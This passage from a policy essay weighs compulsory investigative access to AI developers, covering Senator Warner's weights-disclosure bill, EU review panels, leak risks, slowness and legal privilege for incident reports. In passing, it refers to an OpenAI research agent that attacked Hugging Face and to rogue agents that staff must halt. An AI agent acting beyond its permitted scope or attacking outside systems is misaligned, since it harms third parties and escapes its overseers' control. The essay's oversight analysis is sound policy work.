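A separate bill from Senator Mark Warner would require developers to give the NSA a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST and incident databases. Fines for noncompliance would start at $100,000 a day while the model remained available. At that minimum, a company would pay $36.5 million for a full year, which might not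 deter a large developer.

The U.S. Senate text (2026) lists attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning, model theft and attempts to defeat safety controls. It refers to NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, so the taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote as guidance could gain a legal role. But the rule on early access depends on a model reaching the market, so it would not have given the NSA the research model that attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI did not plan to sell.

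### The case for compulsory access

Supporters of compulsory access argue that a company should not set the limits of an investigation into itself. OpenAI let outsiders study its agents' behaviour, but not the effectiveness of its safeguards or the quality of its own response. After that investigation, some experts called for a new federal investigative agency. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes the argument that "luck is no substitute for the law". *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) calls for the government to evaluate systemic failures to support meaningful regulation.

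Compulsory disclosure would also be fairer to companies that already disclose their failures. Anthropic's models appear often in METR's incident catalogue, probably because the company reports more than its competitors do. Under a voluntary system, a company that reports candidly looks worse than one that stays silent. If every developer had to answer the same questions, candid companies would be at less of a disadvantage and it would be easier to compare developers meaningfully.

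Opponents can reply that companies forced to cooperate may give investigators only what the law requires. The METR and Redwood researchers say OpenAI cooperated readily with them, but a company might be more guarded with an agency that could fine it. But voluntary and compelled cooperation can work together, as when the AI Office holds a dialogue before making a formal request. A company that knows the Office can compel an answer has more reason to give a full one voluntarily.

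### Objections and replies

Officials could use a review body with compulsory powers to investigate companies they dislike and ignore failures by their allies. A new government can also stop an investigation by dismissing the investigators, as the end of the Cyber Safety Review Board showed. Fixed terms, members from both parties and a duty to publish would help, although a hostile government could still cut the budget. The EU's panel has some protection because the AI Act requires it to exist, but the AI Office can close the panel's alerts, possibly without the public knowing.

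The risk of leaks is a better reason to limit what investigators collect than to deny them access. A model's weights are valuable to thieves and foreign governments, so every copy needs protection, and transcripts can reveal security flaws that others have not yet fixed. But investigators can often study an agent's behaviour at the company, as happened during the six-day visit to OpenAI, without copying the weights. Warner's bill would create a larger risk because the NSA would receive the weights of every frontier model intended for the market, even if nothing had gone wrong.

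Strict secrecy like that in the EU's rules also makes mistakes harder to catch, because if only three members can see the evidence, few colleagues can check their work. A board could address this by letting more members read the records under supervision and by publishing a version without the dangerous details.

The record supports the complaint that official bodies are slow. The Commission took almost a year to appoint experts after calling for them. The Cyber Safety Review Board published its Microsoft report almost nine months after the company disclosed the intrusion, and an AI developer may replace its models in that time. Slowness is a less serious fault in a review body because a company's own staff have to stop a running agent. Lessons about ignored alerts, weak isolation or lost messages stay useful after the model has been replaced. The body could also publish an early account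 of the facts and examine the causes later, much as METR has suggested.

Finding enough experts is a harder problem. The people who understand these systems best often work for developers or for the few organizations that developers give access to, and governments usually pay less than either. Wijk, Gleave and Hobbhahn may be excellent choices for the EU's panel, but each new review body will want to recruit from the same small group. Compulsory access might ease the shortage over time, because more researchers could learn to investigate agents if they did not need a developer's invitation to see real incidents.

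Hoefer describes a further difficulty, which also applies to mandatory reports. A candid report states what failed, when the company discovered it and which safeguards fell short, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know, so engineers who expect their words to be used in court may write less. Air accident investigation offers a partial answer. US law bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board reports in lawsuits for damages, although plaintiffs can still seek the underlying facts by other means. A similar rule for AI incidents would encourage honest analysis without giving companies immunity, provided it did not protect those that concealed an incident or destroyed its records.
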